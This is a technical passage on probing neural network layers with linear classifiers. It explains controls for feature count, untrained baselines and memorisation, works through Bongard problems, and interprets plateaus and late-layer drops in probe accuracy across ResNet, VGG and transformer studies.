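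Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, used PCA to check whether the size of a layer explained its accuracy. They fitted linear probes to the last four layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10C, a set of similar photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The features were flattened maps, which get smaller with depth, so in this case the earlier layers had the advantage in size. They then reduced every layer to 512 dimensions:

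| Layer | Features before PCA | Accuracy before PCA | Accuracy at 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 was the best both before and after PCA, and Uselis and Oh concluded that dimensionality alone doesn't drive the differences between layers. This is convincing for layer 6, which kept most of its lead after losing seven eighths of its dimensions. It is less convincing for layer 5, whose lead over layer 8 shrank from 4.4 points to 1.5, and whose lead over layer 7 shrank from 3.9 points to 0.1. The cause could be the smaller number of inputs or the information that PCA discarded, and the experiment can't separate the two. Layer 7 improved slightly with fewer dimensions, possibly because its probe had overfitted before. Layer 8 already had 512 features, so PCA only rotated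 them.

The experiment doesn't apply directly to a pooled accuracy curve, because the number of pooled features grows with depth, whereas the number of features in the experiment fell. Its images also came from a different distribution than the network's training images. Uselis and Oh's results on ordinary test images are more relevant. Accuracy generally rose with depth even though the number of flattened features fell, so a growing number of inputs can't have caused the rise.

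**Grid pooling to equal length.** Another way to match feature counts is to average the layers with fewer channels over grid cells, which keeps some spatial information that global average pooling (GAP) discards. In ResNet-50, dividing the first stage's maps into 2 × 4 cells gives 256 × 8 = 2,048 features. A 2 × 2 grid gives the same number for the second stage, as do a 1 × 2 grid for the third and GAP for the fourth. The cells divide the maps evenly in every stage.

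All layers then have 2,048 features, without any being discarded. But the early layers' features now include some spatial information that the last stage lacks, which biases the comparison towards the early layers. Activations in different cells of the same map also tend to rise and fall together, so 256 channels in eight cells usually vary in fewer independent directions than 2,048 separate channels would. If a late layer still does better, it does so despite the early layers' spatial information, but its higher effective dimension may have helped.

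A researcher can avoid matching by choosing a network with the same number of features at every layer. The vision transformers that Uselis and Oh tested have this property, as did the small convolutional network that Montavon and colleagues used for digits. For a claim about ResNet-50, a researcher could train a variant with a constant channel count, but the variant is a different network and may distribute computation differently across layers.

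### The untrained baseline

The untrained baseline repeats the measurement on the same architecture with random weights. Its channel counts, map sizes and receptive fields match those of the trained network at every depth, so any effect they have without learning appears in both curves.

In Alain and Bengio's digit network, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. The random layers thus removed three quarters of the errors that a linear classifier makes on the pixels. A researcher who saw only that fall could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the network had learned increasingly abstract features.

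Random filters can do this because most of them respond more strongly to some patterns than to others. A 5 × 5 filter whose random weights are larger on the left than on the right acts as a weak detector of vertical edges. After a rectifier and pooling, its output is higher for a striped shirt than for a clear sky, wherever the stripes are. Hundreds of such filters can produce a rough description of an image's texture.

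Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, had found the same effect on photographs. They compared systems with one or two stages of filtering, nonlinearity and pooling on Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 photographs in 101 object categories. Random filters in both stages gave almost 63% accuracy, while filters learned first without labels and then refined with labels gave just over 65%. The random filters worked this well only with suitable nonlinearities and pooling, so accuracy depended heavily on the architecture.

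In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) attributed a surprisingly large fraction of the performance of some leading methods to the architecture alone. They proposed using random weights to compare candidate architectures quickly, without training each one.

These results come from small image collections, where filters have few examples to learn from and simple texture helps a lot with classification. The advantage of a trained network over a random one is probably much greater on ImageNet. The early results therefore can't be used as the baseline to subtract from the ResNet-50 curve, and each study has to measure its own.

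Three details of the procedure matter:

- Batch normalisation needs new averages. A newly initialised network usually stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every channel, so in evaluation mode its normalisation layers do almost nothing. In a deep residual network, the activations can then grow from block to block. Running some training images through the network in training mode, with its weights fixed, fills in realistic averages. After that, the network can return to evaluation mode.
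- The probes need their own search for λ, because a badly fitted baseline would exaggerate the effect of training.
- The baseline should be an average over several random networks, reported with their spread.

The gap between the trained and untrained curves at a given layer measures how much training improved linear readability there. Suppose the untrained network scores 5% after its first stage and 8% after its last, while the trained one scores 12% and 69%. The trained curve rises by 57 points and the untrained curve by only 3, so architecture and channel count without learning account for little of the trained curve's rise. If the untrained curve rose by 30 points instead, we would have to be much more cautious about attributing the trained curve's rise to learning.

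However, subtracting the curves doesn't separate the effect of architecture on accuracy from the effect of learning. Training may replace the random features rather than add to them, and a wide layer may help a trained network far more than a random one. Random channels may also be more redundant than learned ones, so equal channel counts don't guarantee equal effective dimensions. The baseline therefore complements the size-matching methods but can't replace them.

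### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Comparing against an untrained network tests what the features contribute, and random labels can be used to test what the probe contributes. The simplest way to randomize the labels is to shuffle them among the training images before fitting the probe, keeping the trained network and the images the same.

Training accuracy on the shuffled labels shows how much the probe can memorise. If it is near 100% at the last stage and 75% at the first, the training accuracies on the real labels aren't comparable between stages. The shuffled probe should use the λ chosen for the real labels. A new search on validation images would tend to pick a very large λ, since nothing learned from random labels generalises, and the shuffled probe would no longer show how much the real probe could memorise.

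Test accuracy on shuffled labels should be at chance at every layer. If the test images keep their real labels, accuracy well above chance suggests that the shuffling went wrong. If each photograph keeps its random label in the test set, accuracy well above chance suggests that the test images include near-copies of some training photographs. Accuracy at chance doesn't show that the real probe hasn't memorised its training data, because chance is expected however much the probe has memorised.

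Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem for probes on language models with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The same words recur in the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised their labels scores above chance. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, much of its accuracy may come from memorisation.

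Photographs don't recur as words do, so an image version of this control has to create the repetition. One option is to take 1,000 photographs, give each a random label, and make several versions of each by cropping, shifting or changing the brightness. The probe trains on some versions and is tested on the others, so it can do well only by recognising individual photographs. If accuracy on this task rises with depth as steeply as accuracy on the real classes, the later layers have become better at separating images in general, and the rise on the real classes is little evidence about classes in particular. A late layer might also score lower on this control than an early one if it has discarded details that distinguish photographs of the same class.

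Another option is to treat each object class as a "word". This suits probes for broad properties, such as whether a photograph shows a living thing. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gets one of two labels at random, and the probe is tested on new photographs from the same classes. If a late layer gathers each class into a tight cluster, separating the photographs is nearly the same as separating the 1,000 cluster centres, so Cover's numbers for 1,000 images apply to the 1,000 classes. If the centres are in general position, a probe with 2,048 features can fit any division of the classes into two groups, while a probe with 256 features can fit almost none of the random divisions.

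A pooled probe on the last stage could therefore identify living things by memorising which classes are living, even if the layer had no direction that represented living things in general. The control task would reveal this, because the probe would also do well on the random division. With only 100 classes, even the 256 features of the first stage would be enough for this if its clusters were as tight as those of the last stage. Testing the probe on classes left out of its training set is also useful, because a memorised list doesn't cover them.

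### Choosing controls

Comparing layers within the same stage is the control that takes the least work, because it needs no new probes. The other controls address different objections, so a study of depth usually needs more than one.

| Possible cause of a rise | Control | Main weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Later stages have more channels | Compare blocks within a stage | Extra width may take several blocks to have an effect |
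| The probe has more inputs at later layers | Random channel subsets, averaged over draws | Misses specialised channels in wide layers |
| The inputs span more independent directions | Random projection or PCA to a common size | Projection buries weak channels, and PCA drops directions with little variation |
| Early layers lose more spatial arrangement in pooling | Grids chosen so that all layers have equal length | Gives early layers positional information that late layers lack |
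| The architecture separates classes without learning | Untrained baseline, averaged over several networks | Random channels may be more redundant than learned ones |
| The probe memorises training images | Held-out images, with training accuracy on shuffled labels as a check | Shuffled labels give chance accuracy on test images however much the probe memorises |
| The probe recognises individual photographs | Random labels shared by all versions of a photograph | Late layers may discard the details that this task needs |
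| The probe learns a list of classes instead of a broad property | Random labels shared by all photographs of a class | Depends on the number of classes and how tightly they cluster |

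## A worked example with twelve images: Bongard problems

With very few training images, a probe can easily find a rule that fits them by luck, and every extra channel makes this more likely. Bongard problems are an extreme case because each gives only twelve images. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, designed these puzzles in the 1960s to test pattern recognition. Each has six simple black-and-white drawings on the left that obey one rule, and six on the right that obey another. The solver has to put both rules into words. In problem 6, for example, the drawings on the left show triangles and those on the right quadrangles. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) also describes problem 24, where only one side contains circles, and problem 8, where the shapes are towards the right of the frame on one side and towards the left on the other.

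Kharagorgiev (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, turned the puzzles into a sorting task. The solver sees five labelled drawings from each side and has to decide which of the remaining two belongs on the left and which on the right.

### Turning a drawing into 1,050 binary features

Ten drawings are far too few to train a convolutional network, so Kharagorgiev trained one on a million computer-generated images. Each image contained one shape from 24 classes, with random position, size and rotation. The network had nine convolutional layers and classified the shapes with 84.8% accuracy. The solver then used the network, without further training, to extract features from the puzzle drawings.

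The solver took features from layers 6 to 10. The numbering starts at 0 and includes two pooling steps, so these are the last five convolutional layers. They have 128, 128, 256, 512 and 26 channels, or 1,050 feature maps in total. The solver normalised the maps and applied a thresholded maximum to each, which gave one binary feature per map that was 1 if any value exceeded 0.3 and 0 otherwise. All five layers have maps of 26 × 26, so the maximum always covers 676 positions and map size doesn't favour any depth.

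A binary feature of this kind can't count, because it equals 1 whether there is one strong response or five. It also ignores position, so the solver could distinguish the two sides of problem 8 only through indirect traces of position, such as those left by padding. The solver may therefore fail on a puzzle because of the pooling rather than because the network lacks the concept.

### Finding a rule with one feature

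By Cover's theorem, a linear probe with 1,050 features can fit any labelling of ten images in general position. Kharagorgiev used a much simpler classifier, a decision stump, which classifies using one feature. The solver searched for features with the same value on all five training images from the left and the opposite value on all five from the right.

In problem 6, six features qualified: 260, 286, 518, 616, 731 and 831. Each was 0 for the five triangles and 1 for the five quadrangles. The solver then checked their values on the two test images. Features 260, 286, 518 and 831 were 1 for both images, and feature 616 was 0 for both. Only feature 731 differed between the two images, so the solver used it and answered correctly.

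This validation step uses the fact that the two test images belong to different classes, but not their correct labels. A solver with only a single new drawing to classify couldn't make this check. Without it, a solver that took the first feature on the list would have used feature 260 and classified both test images as quadrangles.

Validation can't detect a rule that gets the two test images the wrong way round. In problem 62, features 869 and 941 each separated the training images and distinguished the two test images, but both gave the wrong answer.

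If several rules pass, the solver uses the first one, and if none passes, it gives no answer. It answered 47 of 232 problems and got 41 of those right, or 87%. If it had guessed on the other 185, its expected score across all 232 would have been about 58%.

### How much luck could explain

Suppose that all 1,050 features were independent fair coins, with no connection to the drawings. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and two of these separate the classes: five zeros followed by five ones, or the reverse. The expected number of features that separate the training images by luck is therefore

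$$1{,}050 \times \frac{2}{1{,}024} \approx 2.05$$

Half of these would also differ on the two test images, so about one feature per problem would pass validation by chance, and its answer would be right half the time. Finding one validated feature in problem 6 is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about triangles.

Under this model, at least one feature would pass validation in about 64% of problems, so the solver would answer about 149 of the 232 and get about 74 right. It actually gave far fewer answers, and a much larger share of them were correct.

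One reason for the smaller number of answers is probably that real features are rarely balanced. If a feature is 1 for a share *q* of drawings, the probability that it separates ten of them by luck is

$$2q^5(1-q)^5$$

For *q* = 0.9, this is about 165 times lower than for a fair coin. Since one value above 0.3 anywhere in a map makes the feature 1, many features may be 1 for almost every drawing. Real features are also correlated. If several channels respond to nearly the same shapes, a lucky match in one tends to come with matches in the others. Correlation doesn't change the average number of lucky features, but it concentrates them in fewer problems.

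Neither departure affects the expected accuracy of lucky rules. If a feature has no connection to the two classes but differs on the test images, it is equally likely to be right or wrong, whatever its value of *q*. Correlation between features doesn't change this, because the solver gives only one answer per problem. If all 47 answers came from lucky rules, the chance of getting at least 41 right would be about one in 11 million. This figure assumes the problems are independent, which is only roughly true because some have similar rules.

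The six wrong answers also give a rough estimate of how many rules were lucky. A lucky rule would be right about half the time, so if the other rules were always right, six errors would imply about 12 lucky rules. The remaining 35 or so answers would then come from features actually related to the difference between the two sides.

That connection may still be indirect. For example, a feature that responds to right angles would separate most squares and rectangles from most triangles without representing the number of sides. The result shows that many of the selected features carried over to another pair of drawings from the same puzzle, but not that they matched the rule its author intended.

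### Why layer 9 supplies so many rules

Under the fair-coin model, a layer with more channels also produces more lucky rules:

| Layer | Channels | Receptive field in pixels | Expected lucky features separating ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 30 × 30 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 128 | 38 × 38 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 256 | 46 × 46 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 512 | 54 × 54 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 26 | 54 × 54 | 0.05 |

Layer 9 supplies 49% of the features, so about half of the useful ones would be there even if they were equally common in every layer. If the feature numbers follow layer order, which seems likely, layer 9 contains features 513 to 1,024. That range includes four of the six candidates in problem 6 and both of those in problem 62. If six candidates were drawn at random from all 1,050 features, at least four would come from layer 9 about a third of the time. The concentration in problem 6 is therefore no evidence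 that layer 9 is more abstract than the others.

Counting only the rules that the solver finally uses would introduce another bias. The solver uses the first rule that passes validation, so if it searches the layers from first to last, the count would include only the earliest layer with a valid rule, even when later layers also have one.

A fair accuracy curve would need a separate search in each layer:

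1. Use the same number of channels from every layer, averaging over random draws as in the earlier channel-count controls. Layer 10 limits this number to 26. Leaving it out would allow 128.
2. Choose the threshold separately for each layer on one set of puzzles, and test it on another. With a fixed threshold of 0.3, one layer's features could be almost always 1 and another's almost always 0.
3. Test all 36 ways of holding out one drawing from each side. The original solver's result for each puzzle depends on a single pair.
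4. Record how often each layer gives an answer and how often that answer is right. To combine these into a single score, count each unanswered test as half right.
5. Repeat the measurement with untrained networks, and compute intervals by resampling whole puzzles, since the 36 tests of one puzzle share most of their drawings.

The features can be used to estimate luck better than the fair-coin model does. There are 126 ways to divide ten images into two groups of five, and a feature that is 1 for exactly five training images matches one of them. If the feature has no connection to the classes, the probability that it matches the correct division is 1/126. The expected number of lucky rules in each layer is therefore the number of such features divided by 126. This estimate doesn't assume that the features are balanced or independent.

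### Standardising within each problem

Standardising lets a probe use features that vary little without needing large weights. It also helps classifiers that compare distances between feature vectors. For example, if one channel ranges from 9 to 11 because line thickness varies, while another is 0.1 for triangles and 0.3 for quadrangles, the distances depend mostly on line thickness unless the features are standardised.

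Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature from the labelled images of a single problem, and used them to standardise those images and the test images. They tested this on Bongard-LOGO, a large collection of generated puzzles with geometric drawings, and on about 200 classic Bongard problems. Guessing gives 50% on both. The table shows accuracy before and after standardisation for three simple classifiers:

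| Classifier | Bongard-LOGO | Classic Bongard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 67.1% → 73.0% | 57.5% → 57.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 69.2% → 74.0% | 60.1% → 61.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% → 74.2% | 56.8% → 58.1% |

Standardisation added about 5 to 10 points on Bongard-LOGO but at most 1.3 points on the classic problems. The gain for the nearest class mean on the classic problems is smaller than the reported error margin. Both tests used features from a network trained on Bongard-LOGO, so the classic problems involved a distribution shift. If that network doesn't represent the relevant property, rescaling its features can't add it.

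Statistics from the individual problem aren't always better than statistics from a larger dataset. Raghuraman and colleagues compared statistics from each problem with those from the whole training set on Bongard-HOI, a set of puzzles using photographs of people interacting with objects. The support vector machine gained about 1.5 points with either method, while nearest neighbours gained 5.9 points with statistics from each problem and 2.4 with those from the training set. Since a pooled probe is also a linear classifier, the support vector machine's result is probably the better guide to what a probe would gain.

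Kharagorgiev's solver might also benefit from thresholds that adapt to each problem. If a channel's maximum is 0.5 for triangles and 0.9 for quadrangles, a threshold of 0.3 gives 1 for both, whereas a threshold at the average maximum across the ten images would separate them. But adaptive thresholds also let more unrelated features separate the images by chance. If the search could choose the best threshold for each feature, an unrelated feature without tied values would separate the ten images with probability 1/126. The expected number of such chance separations would rise from about two to more than eight per problem.

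### Current models on Bongard problems

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can attempt the original task of stating the rule. In tests by Wüst and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of Bongard's 100 problems. The *Bongard in Wonderland* project page later listed 53 solved for o3 and 64 for GPT-5, but both models still failed on problems that people find trivial, such as problem 8. The average person solves about 47 of the 99 problems numbered 2 to 100.

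*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of those 99 problems on its own, and 51 when it could also write programs to check candidate rules. The puzzles have been in print since 1970 and their solutions are online, so models may have seen the answers in training. To check for memorisation, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides in a sorting task, and accuracy barely changed. This is a weak check because the sorting task gave the model the rule.

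Newly generated puzzles avoid most of this problem. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) tested GPT-6-Sol on two sets of them without training it on the task. It chose the correct rule from a list 69% of the time on the first set and 84% on the second, whose rules combined simpler ones. When it had to explain the rule in its own words, another model judged only 21% of its explanations correct on the first set and 5% on the second.

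## Reading the accuracy curve across layers

Studies often reduce an accuracy curve to the single layer where a property "emerges". Few curves jump suddenly, so the layer a study reports depends heavily on its rule for choosing one.

### Three rules that name different layers

The threshold rule picks the first layer whose probe reaches a fixed share of the final accuracy, such as 95%. The largest-gain rule picks the layer that improves most on the one before it. A change-point rule fits a simple model to the whole curve, for example two straight lines that meet at layer *k*:

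$$a(\ell) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\ell + \gamma \max(0,\ \ell - k)$$

Here *a* is the accuracy at layer ℓ. The slope is β before layer *k* and β + γ after it, and all four constants are fitted to minimize the sum of squared errors.

Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 curve climbs from 6% accuracy after the first block to 69% after the last. Applied to those 16 blocks, the rules give:

| Rule | Block |
|---|---|
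| Meeting point of two fitted lines | 10 |
| First above 50% of the last probe's accuracy | 11 |
| Largest single gain | 14 |
| First above 95% of the last probe's accuracy | 16 |
| First above 95% of the network's own accuracy | none |

The fitted lines rise by 2.8 points per block up to block 10 and by 6.1 points per block after it, so the change point marks where accuracy starts to rise faster. The largest gain marks the block that improves the probe's accuracy most, and the threshold marks the earliest block where accuracy is nearly full. Each is a reasonable meaning of "emerges", so a study has to specify which one it uses.

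The threshold rule also needs a definition of final accuracy. The last row of the table uses the accuracy of the network's own classifier, about 77%, and is empty because no probe reaches 95% of that. The block the rule selects also depends on the share chosen. On this curve, 85% of the last probe's accuracy gives block 14, 88% gives block 15 and 90% gives block 16.

For a yes-or-no property, the threshold should be a fraction of the gain over chance. If the final accuracy is 52%, 95% of it is 49.4%, so a probe that guesses at random on the raw pixels already passes.

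The location of the largest gain depends on how closely the probes are spaced. With a probe after every third block, starting from the first, the largest gain on the ResNet-50 curve falls between blocks 13 and 16, and applying the rule gives block 16 instead of block 14.

Each of these answers needs an interval. A researcher can get one from the paired bootstrap by recomputing the whole curve for each resampled set of test images and recording the layer that the rule selects.

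The intervals can be wide. On the ResNet-50 curve, moving the change point to block 9 or block 11 makes the squared errors only about a fifth larger, so the evidence for block 10 is weak. The largest gain is 10 points, and the next largest, at blocks 9 and 16, are 8 points each. If a study used 1,000 test images and only one of two neighbouring probes was right on 200 of them, each gain would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to rank a 10-point gain above an 8-point gain with any confidence.

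The threshold rule is least stable where the curve is nearly flat. If accuracy rises by 0.2 points per layer, an error of one point can move the crossing by five layers. Noise also tends to make the first crossing too early, because any of several layers whose true accuracy is just below the threshold can exceed it by chance. Requiring all later layers to stay above the threshold reduces this bias, but a curve that falls at the end would need a different rule.

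### A steady rise can hide sudden changes

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) compared pooled probes with a clustering method that uses no labels, and found that the network sorts images into classes much less gradually than an accuracy curve that climbs at nearly every step suggests. The comparison used ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. The probes were trained on five sixths of the photographs and scored on the rest.

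The clustering method treats each image as a point in a layer's activation space and uses the distances to its nearest neighbours to estimate how crowded the space around it is. It then finds density peaks, which are crowded regions with clearly emptier space between them, and assigns every image to a peak. Labels are used only after clustering, to compute the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely the clusters match the known classes. The index is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match.

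The probes' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost in a straight line and reached its maximum only after layer 151. The clusters changed at a few layers. At layer 34 the images formed a single peak. At layer 97 there were two, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of objects. The index for this broad division climbed to 0.22 by layer 142, while the index for the 300 classes stayed near 0. Then the two large peaks broke up. Layer 145 had peaks for groups such as dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles, and layer 148 had peaks for some single classes, such as piggy banks. By the end of the network the index for the 300 classes had reached 0.55.

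A probe can miss such changes because it can separate two classes perfectly even when there is no gap between them. If 100 images were evenly spaced along a line, with cats on the left half and dogs on the right, one threshold would separate them, but a clustering method would find only one group. If the next layer pushed the two halves apart, the clustering method would find two groups, while the probe's accuracy would stay at 100%. In Doimo's experiment, the accuracy of the probe for animals against objects levelled off around layer 124, so it is about the same in layers with two large groups as in layers where those groups have split into hundreds of small ones.

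Clustering has limitations too. Between layers 34 and 142, the probe for the 300 classes kept improving although the clusters didn't reflect those classes, so a low index doesn't mean that a class is hard to decode. The method can also merge groups that are still distinct. In VGG-19, a max-pooling step moved the animal and object peaks closer together and the method counted them as one, so the index fell even though the two populations hadn't mixed.

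### A plateau, and what the later layers do

Some accuracy curves plateau well before the output. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. They fitted linear probes at every layer and used the threshold rule to locate the start of the plateau. They called the layers before the plateau the extractor and the layers on it the tunnel.

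| Network | Training images | First layer above 95% of final accuracy | First layer above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The VGG-19 curves bend so sharply that both thresholds give the same layer. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three percentage points moves the boundary by nine layers. Even with the threshold fixed at 95%, that network's boundary is layer 19 or 21 in other experiments and descriptions in the same paper. The ResNet-34 boundary, layer 20 of 34, is therefore less exact than the VGG-19 boundary, layer 7 of 19.

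The activations keep changing on the plateau. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's activations vary, including only those whose singular value in the covariance matrix is at least a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, the count fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes. Images of the same class moved closer to their common centre, and the centres moved apart. As in the example with cats and dogs, these changes barely affect a probe that can already separate the classes. ResNet-34 compressed less, and its count jumped briefly at layer 29.

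The length of the plateau depends on the network and the task. In fully connected networks of different depths, the extractor always ended at about the fourth layer, and extra layers lengthened the tunnel. Training on fewer classes also made the tunnel longer. The number of images seemed to matter little, since VGG-19's tunnel began at the same layer on CIFAR-10 as on the much larger CINIC-10. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, accuracy dropped only once the network was shorter than the original's extractor. This shows that a shorter network can learn the task, but the long network's predictions may still depend on its later layers.

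Probe accuracy can also stay flat at a low level. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network for handwritten digits, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, which would normally fail to train. It trained once they added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half. The network's accuracy looked fine, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers, although their weights weren't zero. The network had no convolutions, but the diagnosis works for any architecture. If the probes stay poor over many layers and improve abruptly where a skip connection rejoins the main path, the network is probably bypassing those layers.

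A third possibility is that accuracy is already so high that later layers can hardly improve on it, as when a probe gets 99.5% of the test images right. Plotting the cross-entropy loss, or switching to a harder set of labels, shows whether the features are still getting easier for a probe to classify.

### Why small images produce plateaus

Part of the explanation for plateaus is geometric. The receptive field grows with every convolution larger than 1 × 1, and on small images it soon exceeds the whole picture. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, compute its width *r* layer by layer:

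$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\prod_{i<\ell} g_i$$

Here *k* is the filter width and *g* is the stride of each earlier layer, including pooling layers. For the first eight convolutions of VGG-19, this gives receptive fields 3, 5, 10, 14, 24, 32, 40 and 48 pixels wide.

Their border layer is the first layer whose input already has a receptive field wider than the image. A convolution there can't add any new part of the image to a position that already covers all of it. On 32 × 32 pixel images, VGG-19's border layer is the eighth convolution. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) also accepts a field exactly as wide as the image, which makes the seventh convolution the border layer. Both are close to the layer where Masarczyk and colleagues' probe accuracy levelled off on the same architecture and image size.

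Richter and colleagues tested the prediction on four VGG networks of different depths, using CIFAR-10 and then a second dataset at the same resolution. Each time, probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and then leveled off. The same happened in a ResNet-18 without its skip connections and in a VGG-19 with its filters spread out to cover 7 × 7 positions. *Size Matters* (2021) reports that the border layer in VGG-16 was the first layer whose probe matched the full network's accuracy.

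Skip connections delay the plateau, because they carry information with a small receptive field past many layers. For networks that have them, the prediction works if *r* is measured along the path on which the field grows least. Skip connections may be one reason why ResNet-34's plateau started later than VGG-19's. The prediction also fits ResNet-50's steady curve. On that network's shortest paths, the receptive field never gets wider than about 75 pixels, far less than the width of its 224-pixel images, so the rule predicts no plateau.

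The rule is an approximation. A 32-pixel field covers the whole of a 32-pixel image only if it is centred on the image, and a field centred on a corner covers about a quarter of it. Further computation could also still help after the field covers the whole image. *Receptive Field Refinement* calls the analysis an oversimplification that nevertheless predicts well.

Gains in test accuracy suggest that the mismatch is real. When Richter and colleagues replaced all the layers from the border onwards with global average pooling (GAP) and a softmax, and retrained the networks, test accuracy improved in every case. Removing the first two downsampling steps, which slows the growth of the receptive field, also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 82.76% to 92.21% for ResNet-34 and from 84.61% to 91.95% for ResNet-18. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) varied the image size instead, and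 found that ResNet-18's processing was spread most evenly across layers at 224 × 224 pixels, the size the network was designed for.

Anyone who finds a plateau should therefore compute the receptive field at each layer and mark the border layer on the plot. If the plateau starts at that layer, it may reflect the image size more than how hard the property is to extract. This comparison is less exact for GAP probes. Richter and colleagues averaged large maps to a 4 × 4 grid and avoided GAP because they expected such heavy downsampling to distort the results. GAP lowers accuracy most in early layers, so a GAP curve may level off later than theirs.

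### Why accuracy can fall in the last layers

The compression that leaves an accuracy curve flat on the training classes can make the curve fall on other images. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose through the extractor and fell through the tunnel, roughly following the number of directions in which the activations varied. In most experiments, the last layer before the tunnel gave the highest accuracy on the new classes.

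A network that has learned to tell animals from vehicles may map all animals close to one point in its last layers, which doesn't reduce its accuracy on that task. A probe on those layers then has little information for separating foxes from rabbits, although an earlier layer may still represent them differently.

Uselis and Oh studied a different kind of distribution shift, in which the classes stay the same but the circumstances change. One of their nine datasets was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training photographs are men. A classifier can therefore do well on average by relying on signs of gender, yet still fail on blond men. To expose this, they reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst.

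They compared the best earlier layer with the penultimate layer, which most methods use. With probes trained only on the original data, they report that the earlier layer did better by 20% on CelebA and by 7% on CMNIST, a set of coloured digits where the link between colour and digit changes at test time.

The "zero-shot" setting still used labelled images from the shifted distribution to choose the best layer and the probe's settings. Someone with only the original data would probably pick a late layer instead, because accuracy on ordinary test images generally rose with depth. The experiment shows that a better layer often exists, but not how to find it without examples of the shift.

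When the probes could also train on shifted images, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 16.8 points on CMNIST, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In vision transformers, the best earlier layer was 1.1 and 1.3 points better than the penultimate one on the first two datasets and 0.2 points worse on the third. The drop in accuracy in late layers is therefore large in some cases and absent in others. The earlier check with principal component analysis showed that layer size alone doesn't explain it.

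The same network's accuracy curve can therefore rise or fall depending on the test images, so a curve for one dataset does not necessarily hold for another.

### How general the plateau and the fall are

Masarczyk and colleagues found a tunnel in every architecture they tested, but all their images were small and most of their tasks had ten classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied both in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 linear probes for the training classes and for eight other datasets per network. The probes used globally averaged features, so the results apply directly to pooled curves.

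Their main measure is the share of the best accuracy on another dataset that is left at the penultimate layer. If the best layer scores 60% and the penultimate layer 45%, the share is 75%. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel (under 80%), 13 a medium one, 8 a weak one, and 4 practically none (at least 95%). The share depended on how the researchers built and trained the network:

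| Change | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Remove the first two of five max-pooling steps | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Use 17 layers instead of 11 | 89.2% | 69.4% |

The number of classes mattered most in their combined analysis of all the variables. Going from 10 classes to 100 while keeping the training set at 10,000 images greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more images per class had much less effect. Masarczyk and colleagues also found longer tunnels with fewer classes. A plausible reason is that a network with 100 classes to separate can't discard as much variation between images.

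Image resolution affected this measure less than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. Going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels made no clear difference, and Harun and colleagues classify the effect of going to 224 × 224 as small. In one 17-layer VGG variant, though, accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9 with small images and at layer 13 with large ones. Receptive fields can't fully explain the drop at layer 13, because the network's receptive field at its thirteenth convolution is 156 pixels wide, much narrower than the 224-pixel image.

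The start of a plateau is a poor guide to where a fall begins. In the same network with small images, accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, five layers after accuracy on the other datasets started to drop. A researcher who used the threshold rule to choose a layer for new data would have picked one well past the best.

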